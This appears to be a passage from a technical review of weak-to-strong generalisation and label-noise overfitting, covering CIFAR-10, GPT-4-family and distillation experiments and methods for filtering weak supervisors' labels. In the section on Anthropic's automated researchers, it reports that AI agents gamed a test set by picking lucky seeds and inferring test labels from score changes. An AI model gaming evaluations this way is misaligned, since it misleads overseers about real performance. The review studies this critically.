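The experiment differs from the theorems' setting in other ways too. The supervisor has a ReLU, so the symmetry argument no longer implies that it must guess on pairs of faint digits. A supervisor that guessed on these and was right on all other pairs would have an accuracy of 82 per cent, but the actual supervisors were at about 86. The digits are hard to classify because they are faint, whereas the theorem's hard signals are hard because their sign varies. If the smaller gains at 2,000 and 2,500 came from training too long, the students should have been much more accurate earlier in training, but we can't check this with only one accuracy for each size.

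### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

The fall in accuracy with 20,000 pseudo-labels suggests that, with plenty of data, training should stop before the student fits the wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found little need for early stopping in larger image classifiers. They trained networks on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs, and 1,400 automobiles. Each automobile was randomly labelled "cat" or "dog", so the network could fit its label only by memorising it. They measured test error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and tracked the share of automobile labels the network had not yet fitted.

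The networks had about 1, 10 or 100 trainable weights per training image. The simplest had a fixed random first part, and only its output layer was trained. The others were convolutional networks with two, four or six layers, and two residual networks, which are deeper and have connections that skip layers. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained most of them for 1,500 passes over the training images and averaged about 30 runs for each curve. All runs used the same 7,000 images, so they vary only because of the starting weights and the order of the images.

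In the fixed-feature network and in smaller or shallower networks, test error fell at first, then rose as the networks memorised the automobiles. It barely rose in the larger and deeper networks. Their test error was lowest after they had fitted every automobile, so stopping training early would have brought almost no improvement.

One possible explanation is that automobiles look unlike cats and dogs, so a network could memorise them without affecting its other answers. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 additional images of cats and dogs instead of automobiles. About half of these labels were right by chance, so about 10 per cent of the training set had a wrong label. With about 10 or 100 weights per image, the deeper networks again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. Their error then rose less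 than that of the two-layer and fixed-feature networks, although the rise was still visible in some of them. With a more common training recipe (the logistic loss, randomly cropped and mirrored images, and a step size that shrinks over time), deep networks of about 2.7 million weights stayed close to their lowest error.

The automobile result also held in many other settings. For one residual network, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the training set from 1,536 to 9,216 images and the share of random labels up to 80 per cent. Test error always levelled off near its lowest value after the network had fitted the random labels, but that level differed substantially between settings. As with the critical kernel, test error can therefore avoid a late rise even when overfitting is not benign.

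They present their conclusion as an empirical hypothesis, since the runs had a finite length and the training loss was still falling at the end. *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021) reports contrary results for the same two animals. On CIFAR-10 cats and dogs with 20 per cent random label noise, test accuracy fell as the network memorised the wrong labels, and memorisation accelerated when the step size dropped. The network and training settings were different, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it shows that late training can be harmful even when the wrong labels are random.

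The ability to fit every label also does not seem to be enough to cause a late rise in test error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also applied Gaussian kernels of several widths to images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles. All the kernels can reproduce any set of labels, but some had a clear late rise in test error and others had little or none.

### More evidence that size matters

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) kept the type of wrong label fixed and varied the network. They gave 30 per cent of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong class and trained three fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers. Counting the connections gives about 3.7, 9.2 and 14.4 million weights, so even the smallest network has more than 70 weights per training image.

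All three networks learned the correct labels first and eventually fitted correct and wrong labels about equally well. In the smallest network, the test loss rose while it learned the wrong labels and never recovered. In the middle one, the loss stayed roughly flat during this stage. In the largest, it rose between about 100 and 7,000 passes and then fell again, even though the network by then fitted the wrong labels well. Researchers call this pattern epoch-wise double descent. If training had stopped at 7,000 passes, the harm from fitting the wrong labels would have seemed lasting.

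Kubo and colleagues also compared how each network represented correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. In the later layers of the two larger networks, the average activity for the two groups grew apart as the network learned the wrong labels. Test images that the network classified correctly resembled the correctly labelled group, and those it misclassified resembled the wrongly labelled group. The researchers propose that one part of a large network learns the general pattern while the rest memorises the exceptions. This would parallel the two-layer proofs, where the network stores flipped labels in noise vectors. But the middle-sized network separated the groups about as well as the largest and its test loss did not recover, so separation alone isn't enough for recovery.

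The study supports the view that larger networks suffer less from random wrong labels, but depth and number of weights increased together, so the results don't show which of them mattered. Kubo and colleagues call the final state benign overfitting, although a falling test loss does not show that the test error is close to the best possible. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on a different task, modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), with some wrong answers. Beyond a certain size, larger networks usually did better on new sums even after fitting all the wrong answers. With some activation functions, however, accuracy stopped improving within the range of sizes tested, and stronger regularisation could help more than extra neurons.

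### What changes when a network makes the mistakes

A student can learn well despite many random errors in its labels. In *Who Said What* (2017), a network trained on 50,000 MNIST digits had a test error of 1.01 per cent with correct labels, 2.29 per cent when half the labels were wrong and 8.23 per cent when 80 per cent were wrong. Even at 80 per cent, the right class is still the most common label for each digit, because the wrong labels are spread over the nine other classes. According to the paper, the result depends on the errors being random.

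Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, compared random wrong labels with wrong labels based on a network's predictions. They trained a network on correct labels and averaged its predictions over training. For each image, they found the wrong class with the highest average probability, then gave that label to the images where this probability was highest. They then trained networks with the same architecture and settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using either these labels or the same share of random wrong labels.

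The networks fitted the systematic errors more easily than the random ones. With systematic errors, their best test accuracy was much lower, but it fell less from that peak by the end of training. *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) similarly reports that a network trained with random errors first learned mainly the correct labels and reached its best test accuracy early. When the errors came from similarities between images, the network learned correct and wrong labels together from the start.

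These results complicate the idea that systematic errors make late training more harmful. In these experiments, systematic errors did more of their damage early, leaving less accuracy to lose later. In the simulation with 20,000 pseudo-labels, by contrast, the student first became almost perfect and then lost its advantage. The data can explain this difference. The simulated student initially had good evidence about the hard signal from examples that contained both signals, whereas Chen and colleagues gave wrong labels to the images that are hardest for a network and always chose the most plausible wrong class.

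### Why both results can be right

The simulation showed a late decline that was nearly absent in large image networks. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in both the labels and the networks. The simulated student was a two-layer network with about 200,000 weights that learned from a supervisor's mistakes. The large image networks were deeper and learned from random labels.

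| Network | Random labels | A supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Accuracy declines late on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy declines late in the simulation with 20,000 pseudo-labels |
| Large and deep | Little or no decline on CIFAR-10 | Not settled |

The labels could be responsible. In the simulation, both-signal examples lose their influence once the student has fitted them, so only the conflicting labels on hard-only examples still affect it. With random errors among cats and dogs, most labels are still correct for every kind of image. But the networks could be responsible instead, if a large, deep network can store exceptions with little effect on its predictions for new inputs. Two-layer networks declined with both kinds of label, which slightly favours this second explanation, but the declines occurred on different data and may have different causes.

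The unsettled case matters most for the supervision of large models, and existing comparisons cover it only partly. The networks of Chen and colleagues lost accuracy late in training even with random labels, so they were not networks that tolerate random errors. *Strength from Weakness* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 labels from a network with 90 per cent accuracy against labels with random errors at a similar rate, and found that both kinds helped. But it also used true labels, which could correct the errors. Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of supervisor error in a synthetic test with linear classifiers: errors that the student could reproduce exactly, random errors and a mixture. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters a great deal, as well as their number, but a test with linear classifiers does not show whether this is true of deep networks.

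### An experiment that would separate the causes

The missing experiment would train every network on the same images and vary the source of the wrong labels separately from the size and depth of the network. On CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, a small supervisor could label the training images for one group of students. A second group would get the same number of wrong labels in each class, placed at random. A third would get wrong labels at the supervisor's error rate for each level of image difficulty, placed at random within that level. The third group is necessary because a supervisor's errors are concentrated on hard images and are also predictable from the images' content, and either property could cause the harm.

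The experiment would train shallow and deep networks, each with few and with many weights, on each kind of label, and would continue training well after a network has fitted all its labels. If size or depth determines whether overfitting is harmful, large deep networks should keep their best accuracy with all three kinds of label. If the supervisor's errors determine it, the same networks should lose accuracy with the supervisor's labels but not with labels whose errors are placed at random.

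Accuracy against the true labels would not be enough to explain a decline. A student might fall to its supervisor's level because it has learned to make the same mistakes, or because memorised labels disturb its answers at random. Comparing the two models' mistakes on new images would distinguish these causes, since only a student that has copied its supervisor should share most of the supervisor's mistakes. If results vary as much as most of the students' did in the altered-MNIST experiment, reliably detecting a difference of one percentage point would also take about 25 to 120 runs of each kind, instead of five.

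## Experiments with language models

The image experiments did not establish how large, deep networks respond to a supervisor's mistakes. Since 2023, several groups have trained language models, which are networks of this kind, on labels from weaker models. Accuracy sometimes fell during this training. But harmful overfitting requires the student to have fitted all its wrong labels, and no study described here shows that.

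### GPT-4 students and much smaller supervisors

In the best-known tests, from 2023, Burns and colleagues used base models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. These models had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) each supervisor on true labels for half of a task's data, then used its labels for the other half to train a larger student. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels as an upper benchmark for the student's performance.

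They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right on 60 per cent of test inputs, the student on 70 per cent and the ceiling model on 80 per cent, then the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50 per cent. A student at 58 per cent would have a PGR of −10 per cent. The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 78 per cent and the same ceiling, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 50 points.

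Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task: answering yes-or-no questions made from 22 standard language benchmarks, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer (reward modelling). The last column of the table shows how much higher the PGR would have been if they had stopped each run when its accuracy on true labels was highest.

| Task | Supervisor's labels | Passes through the data | PGR | Gain from stopping at the best moment |
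|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Probabilities | 2 | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | About 15 points |
| Chess puzzles | Single moves | 5 | From near 0 to above 40% | Not reported |
| Reward modelling | Probabilities | 1 | About 10%, almost never above 20% | About 5 points |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. In chess, however, some students with much weaker supervisors found the best move less often than they had before fine-tuning. PGR does not show this damage because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the student before fine-tuning.

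### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In reward modelling, test accuracy usually rose throughout training when the student and supervisor were of similar size. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall long before the end of the first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern on the language benchmarks.

A decline this early more likely occurs because the student learns the supervisor's labelling patterns, including its systematic mistakes, and applies them to new inputs. Memorising particular examples probably has little to do with it, since the student has seen each of them at most once. Burns and colleagues call this overfitting to the weak labels, but they distinguish it from the classic kind, in which a model fits specific training examples. The decline they report is also different from harmful overfitting as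 the theorems define it.

Choosing the best time to stop training requires true labels, which a real weak supervisor could not provide. On the language benchmarks, stopping by agreement with the supervisor's labels on held-out data gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping by true labels, and so recovered only about a third of the possible gain. This may be because, as in the two-layer model, a perfect student and one that guesses on hard inputs can agree equally often with the supervisor. The gains are also slightly overstated, since the highest point of a noisy accuracy curve is partly due to luck.

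*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student too long on weak labels. This advice is based on bounds on the student's error and supported by experiments with language models.

### Copied mistakes and the confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer on test inputs. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. Their students agreed more often than that, so they must have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes.

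Such figures can imply that a student repeats many of its supervisor's mistakes even when it is the more accurate of the two. In an invented example, a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and its student is right on 75 per cent and agrees with the supervisor on 85 per cent. Both must then be right on 65 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 20 per cent. Since the supervisor is wrong on 30 per cent, the student has repeated two thirds of its mistakes. A benignly overfitted student in the two-layer theorem would repeat almost none on new inputs.

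Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. This may also be why stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates, which restrict what a network can fit, brought no significant improvement. Burns and colleagues did not tune these methods thoroughly.

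A change to the training target worked much better. The auxiliary confidence loss replaces the supervisor's probability with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer.

The student's own answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, with the cut-off set so that half of each batch is a yes. The weight α on this answer rises from zero during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the supervisor gives a true statement a probability of only 0.2 and a large student classifies it as true, the target once α reaches 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, which corrects the supervisor's wrong label. The mixture can also replace a correct label with a wrong one when the student is wrong, which may be why smaller students did slightly worse with it.

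With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Students also copied fewer mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, using true labels instead of the supervisor's to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 points without the confidence loss, but only about 5 points with it. This is fairly strong evidence that imitating the supervisor had limited these students' performance.

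### What happens with more pseudo-labels

If a student learns its supervisor's habits, training on more pseudo-labels should eventually make it a copy of the supervisor. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) report this outcome in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, using language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. In distillation, a student learns to match another model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Their students started from random weights and learned only from these probabilities. Most work on distillation uses a student smaller than its supervisor, but they also tried larger students.

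Students larger than their supervisor could outperform it when the supervisor had at most 2.72 billion weights and the student had enough computing power for training. In runs with 8 to 512 billion supervisor-labelled tokens, the student's loss first fell below the supervisor's, then rose as the number of tokens increased, until the two were about equal.

Busbridge and colleagues explain the endpoint by pointing out that a larger student can represent the function its supervisor computes, so once it has seen the supervisor's outputs on enough text, it matches them everywhere. They add that this doesn't explain why the student is better in between. Zeinalpour and Najafi regard the result as the first evidence from large language models for the intermediate range of pseudo-labels in their theory of linear students. The distillation runs can't separate the effects of more data and longer training,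 because a student that learns from more tokens also trains for more steps.

Busbridge and colleagues compute the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the student gives to the token that actually comes next in held-out text. This loss is similar to test error against true labels because it is calculated without the supervisor's predictions. But real text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model has a loss above zero. The loss can also rise because a model's probabilities get worse while its most likely token stays the same.

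These runs do not show harmful overfitting as defined for the theorems. Here the student fits the supervisor's probabilities by learning a general rule that also holds on new text, whereas an overfitted student in the two-layer theorem stores each wrong label separately.

### Removing answers the supervisor is unsure of

Several newer methods try to keep wrong labels out of training. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, work with two sets of mathematics problems, the grade-school set GSM8K and the harder MATH. Their supervisors are small chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the students are base models from the same families with 67 or 70 billion. The method has two stages:

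1. The supervisor answers each question ten times. If the most common answer appears often enough, for example in seven of the ten attempts, the question goes into the training set with that answer. The student trains on this set.
2. The trained student answers the discarded questions in the same way. Its consistent answers join the training set, and a fresh copy of the student trains on the combined set.

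The table gives test accuracy, with PGR in brackets.

| Student and test | Unfiltered labels | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% (7.2%) | 80.3% (98.6%) | 81.5% (120.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 18.2% (36.2%) | 34.0% (112.8%) | 35.2% (121.3%) |
| Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% (51.4%) | 71.1% (83.3%) | 72.9% (90.0%) |
| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 16.8% (65.9%) | 21.2% (119.5%) | 21.8% (126.8%) |

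The 18.2 per cent is probably a misprint, since the other figures in its row imply about 23.2 per cent.

The jump in PGR from 7 to 120 per cent is a gain of only 6.3 points in accuracy, because the Llama supervisor and the ceiling were about 5.6 points apart on GSM8K. With 1,319 test questions, sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.1 points, or roughly 20 points of PGR. The first stage clearly helped. The evidence for the second is weaker, because it added only six correct answers for Llama and three for Deepseek on the 500 MATH questions.

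A stricter filter made the labels more accurate but left easier questions. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8 to 4.3 per cent. Beyond some threshold, the student's accuracy fell too. Discarding hard-only examples would do no harm in the two-layer model, but real hard questions seem to help the student, perhaps because the supervisor does better than guessing on some of them.

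Burns and colleagues had less success with filtering. They kept only the 5 to 20 per cent of examples on which the supervisor was most confident, and this stopped helping once the labels were about 70 to 80 per cent accurate. The supervisor in the GSM8K experiment with Llama was also in that range, at about 75 per cent according to the published figures. The tasks differ, but the much stricter filter used by Burns and colleagues may have removed too many useful examples.

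Shi and colleagues attribute the poor results with unfiltered labels to overfitting to the wrong ones. Their evidence is the final accuracy after two passes through the data, which can't show whether the student had fitted the wrong labels or whether its accuracy had been higher earlier. Three of the four students also ended with higher accuracy than their ceiling, a model that had no wrong labels to fit, so avoiding wrong labels can't be the method's only advantage. The solutions written by models may be better training material than the reference solutions.

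### Learning which labels to trust

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) judge the supervisor's labels by its internal activity instead of its stated answers. A small network takes the supervisor's last-layer activity at the end of an answer as input and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They train this network on a dataset with true labels, then apply it to other datasets in the same format. The student trains only on the labels with the highest estimated probabilities.

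Of the labels the method selected, 98 per cent were correct on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and 95 per cent on chess puzzles. The next table compares students trained on the same number of examples from each source. The first two rows are averages over five multiple-choice tests, and the third is for mathematics.

| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Unselected labels | Trusted labels | True labels |
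|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | 4.3% | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |

Training on trusted labels was significantly better than training on true labels in one of eight multiple-choice comparisons, significantly worse in two, and not significantly different in the other five.

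Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which resembles PGR but is measured from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. With unselected labels, the OLMo2 student gained 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points, a recovery of 12 per cent. Its PGR, calculated from the same table, is 83 per cent, but it would have been 81 per cent without any training because the student began far ahead of its supervisor. A high PGR can therefore reflect what a student knew beforehand, and percentages from the two measures are not comparable.

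The damage from unselected labels also varied, with the 13B student losing most of the possible improvement and the 14B student only about an eighth. In mathematics, even the trusted labels were wrong 31 per cent of the time, yet the student achieved 92.5 per cent of the improvement from true labels. One likely reason is the training method, GRPO, which rewards the student's own attempts when they reach the labelled answer. If no attempt reaches a wrong label, all attempts earn the same reward and the example has little or no effect, so the student can ignore many wrong labels instead of fitting them.

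All the students in the table improved when trained on unselected labels. The comparison therefore shows that better labels help, but it doesn't show a decline during training or harmful overfitting. The method also requires true labels from a related dataset, and it worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### Automated researchers at Anthropic

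In April 2026, Anthropic used the same problem to test whether AI systems could do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights as the supervisor and a newer one with 4 billion as the student. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents' work took five more days and 800 cumulative hours, and cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

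The score of 0.97 probably overestimates performance on new data. The agents could submit unlimited predictions to be scored on the test set, and some abused this by selecting lucky random seeds or working out individual test labels from changes in the score. Tests on other tasks are more informative. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code.

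Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. Each reduces the influence of labels that are likely to be wrong:

| Method | PGR | Treatment of doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|
| CCS and evolution strategy | 0.93 | Rarely samples them, then tunes the student without labels, favouring confident answers that don't depend on the order of the two options |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Replaces each label with an estimate that combines the supervisor's label with the student's own judgement |
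| Overlap density | 0.75 | Drops half of the examples, favouring those whose labels match those of similar examples |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains first on the half with the most confident labels, then on everything with smaller steps |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Moves labels towards 50:50 if the student makes little progress in learning them |

The successful methods limited how far the student could fit wrong labels, but most of them also used what the student had already learned. The EM method, for example, corrects a label only if the student can make a usable prediction of its own. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain came from preventing overfitting and how much from better labels. The MDL curriculum ends with three passes over all the labels, including the doubtful ones, yet it still did far better than the methods the researchers had tuned by hand. Training on wrong labels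 late evidently did not ruin the result, at least with small steps and after a good start.

Wen and colleagues also tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which answers people find helpful. The result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the model's initial preferences between answers, which were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences might have worked. The EM method had reached 0.78 on the small models, and this experiment did not test the method that had reached 0.97.

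The study compares final scores. It does not measure how many wrong labels a student fitted or whether the student's accuracy declined during training, so it provides no direct evidence of harmful overfitting.

### How these settings differ from the theorems

The student trained on 75 pseudo-labels in the simulation by Oh and colleagues is still the clearest example of harmful overfitting to a supervisor's labels. Most of the language-model experiments differ from that simulation in four ways, each of which could change the effect of wrong labels.

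The first difference is pretraining. The two-layer student starts from random weights, while the 13B student had an accuracy of 73.8 per cent before it saw any pseudo-labels. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models did about as well on many benchmarks with five examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels. A few labels may be enough to show such a student which task is meant, and later ones can mainly teach it the supervisor's mistakes. Wu and Sahai's linear student is closer to a pretrained model than the two-layer student is, because its features favour the right answer from the start. The students in the distillation experiments were not pretrained, so this difference does not apply to them.

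Many of these studies also use soft labels, which are the supervisor's probabilities instead of its final answers. Each example pushes the student's output in proportion to the difference between the label and the student's probability. If a student gives the true answer a probability of 0.9, a hard wrong label, which counts as 0, pushes that probability down with a strength of 0.9. A soft wrong label of 0.45 pushes it down with half that strength. But a soft label of 0.55, which favours the right answer, also pushes it down, with a strength of 0.35. A student that fitted soft labels exactly would reproduce its supervisor's uncertainty as well as its mistakes.

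Busbridge and colleagues found that students with 198 million weights were well calibrated when they learned from the supervisor's full probabilities, meaning that answers they gave with 70 per cent confidence were right about 70 per cent of the time. Training on more tokens improved their calibration further. Students that learned only from the supervisor's most likely token were overconfident, and training on more tokens worsened their calibration.

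Fine-tuning was also much shorter than training in the simulation with 75 pseudo-labels, which took 2,000 passes through the data. Burns and colleagues made between one and five passes, and Shi and colleagues made two. Nothing suggests that the language models came close to the near-zero training loss in the theorem for the data-scarce regime. Burns and colleagues remark that their students tended to be bad at imitating the weak labels, and that regularisation might matter more if students could fit them well.

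The last difference is that these students rarely or never interpolate. To test the theorems' prediction, a study would have to train a pretrained student on hard pseudo-labels until it reproduced all of them, and report its training accuracy on the wrong ones alongside its test accuracy. Existing studies mostly report test accuracy, label quality or agreement with the supervisor on new inputs. These measures can reveal imitation, but not whether a student could memorise every wrong label harmlessly.
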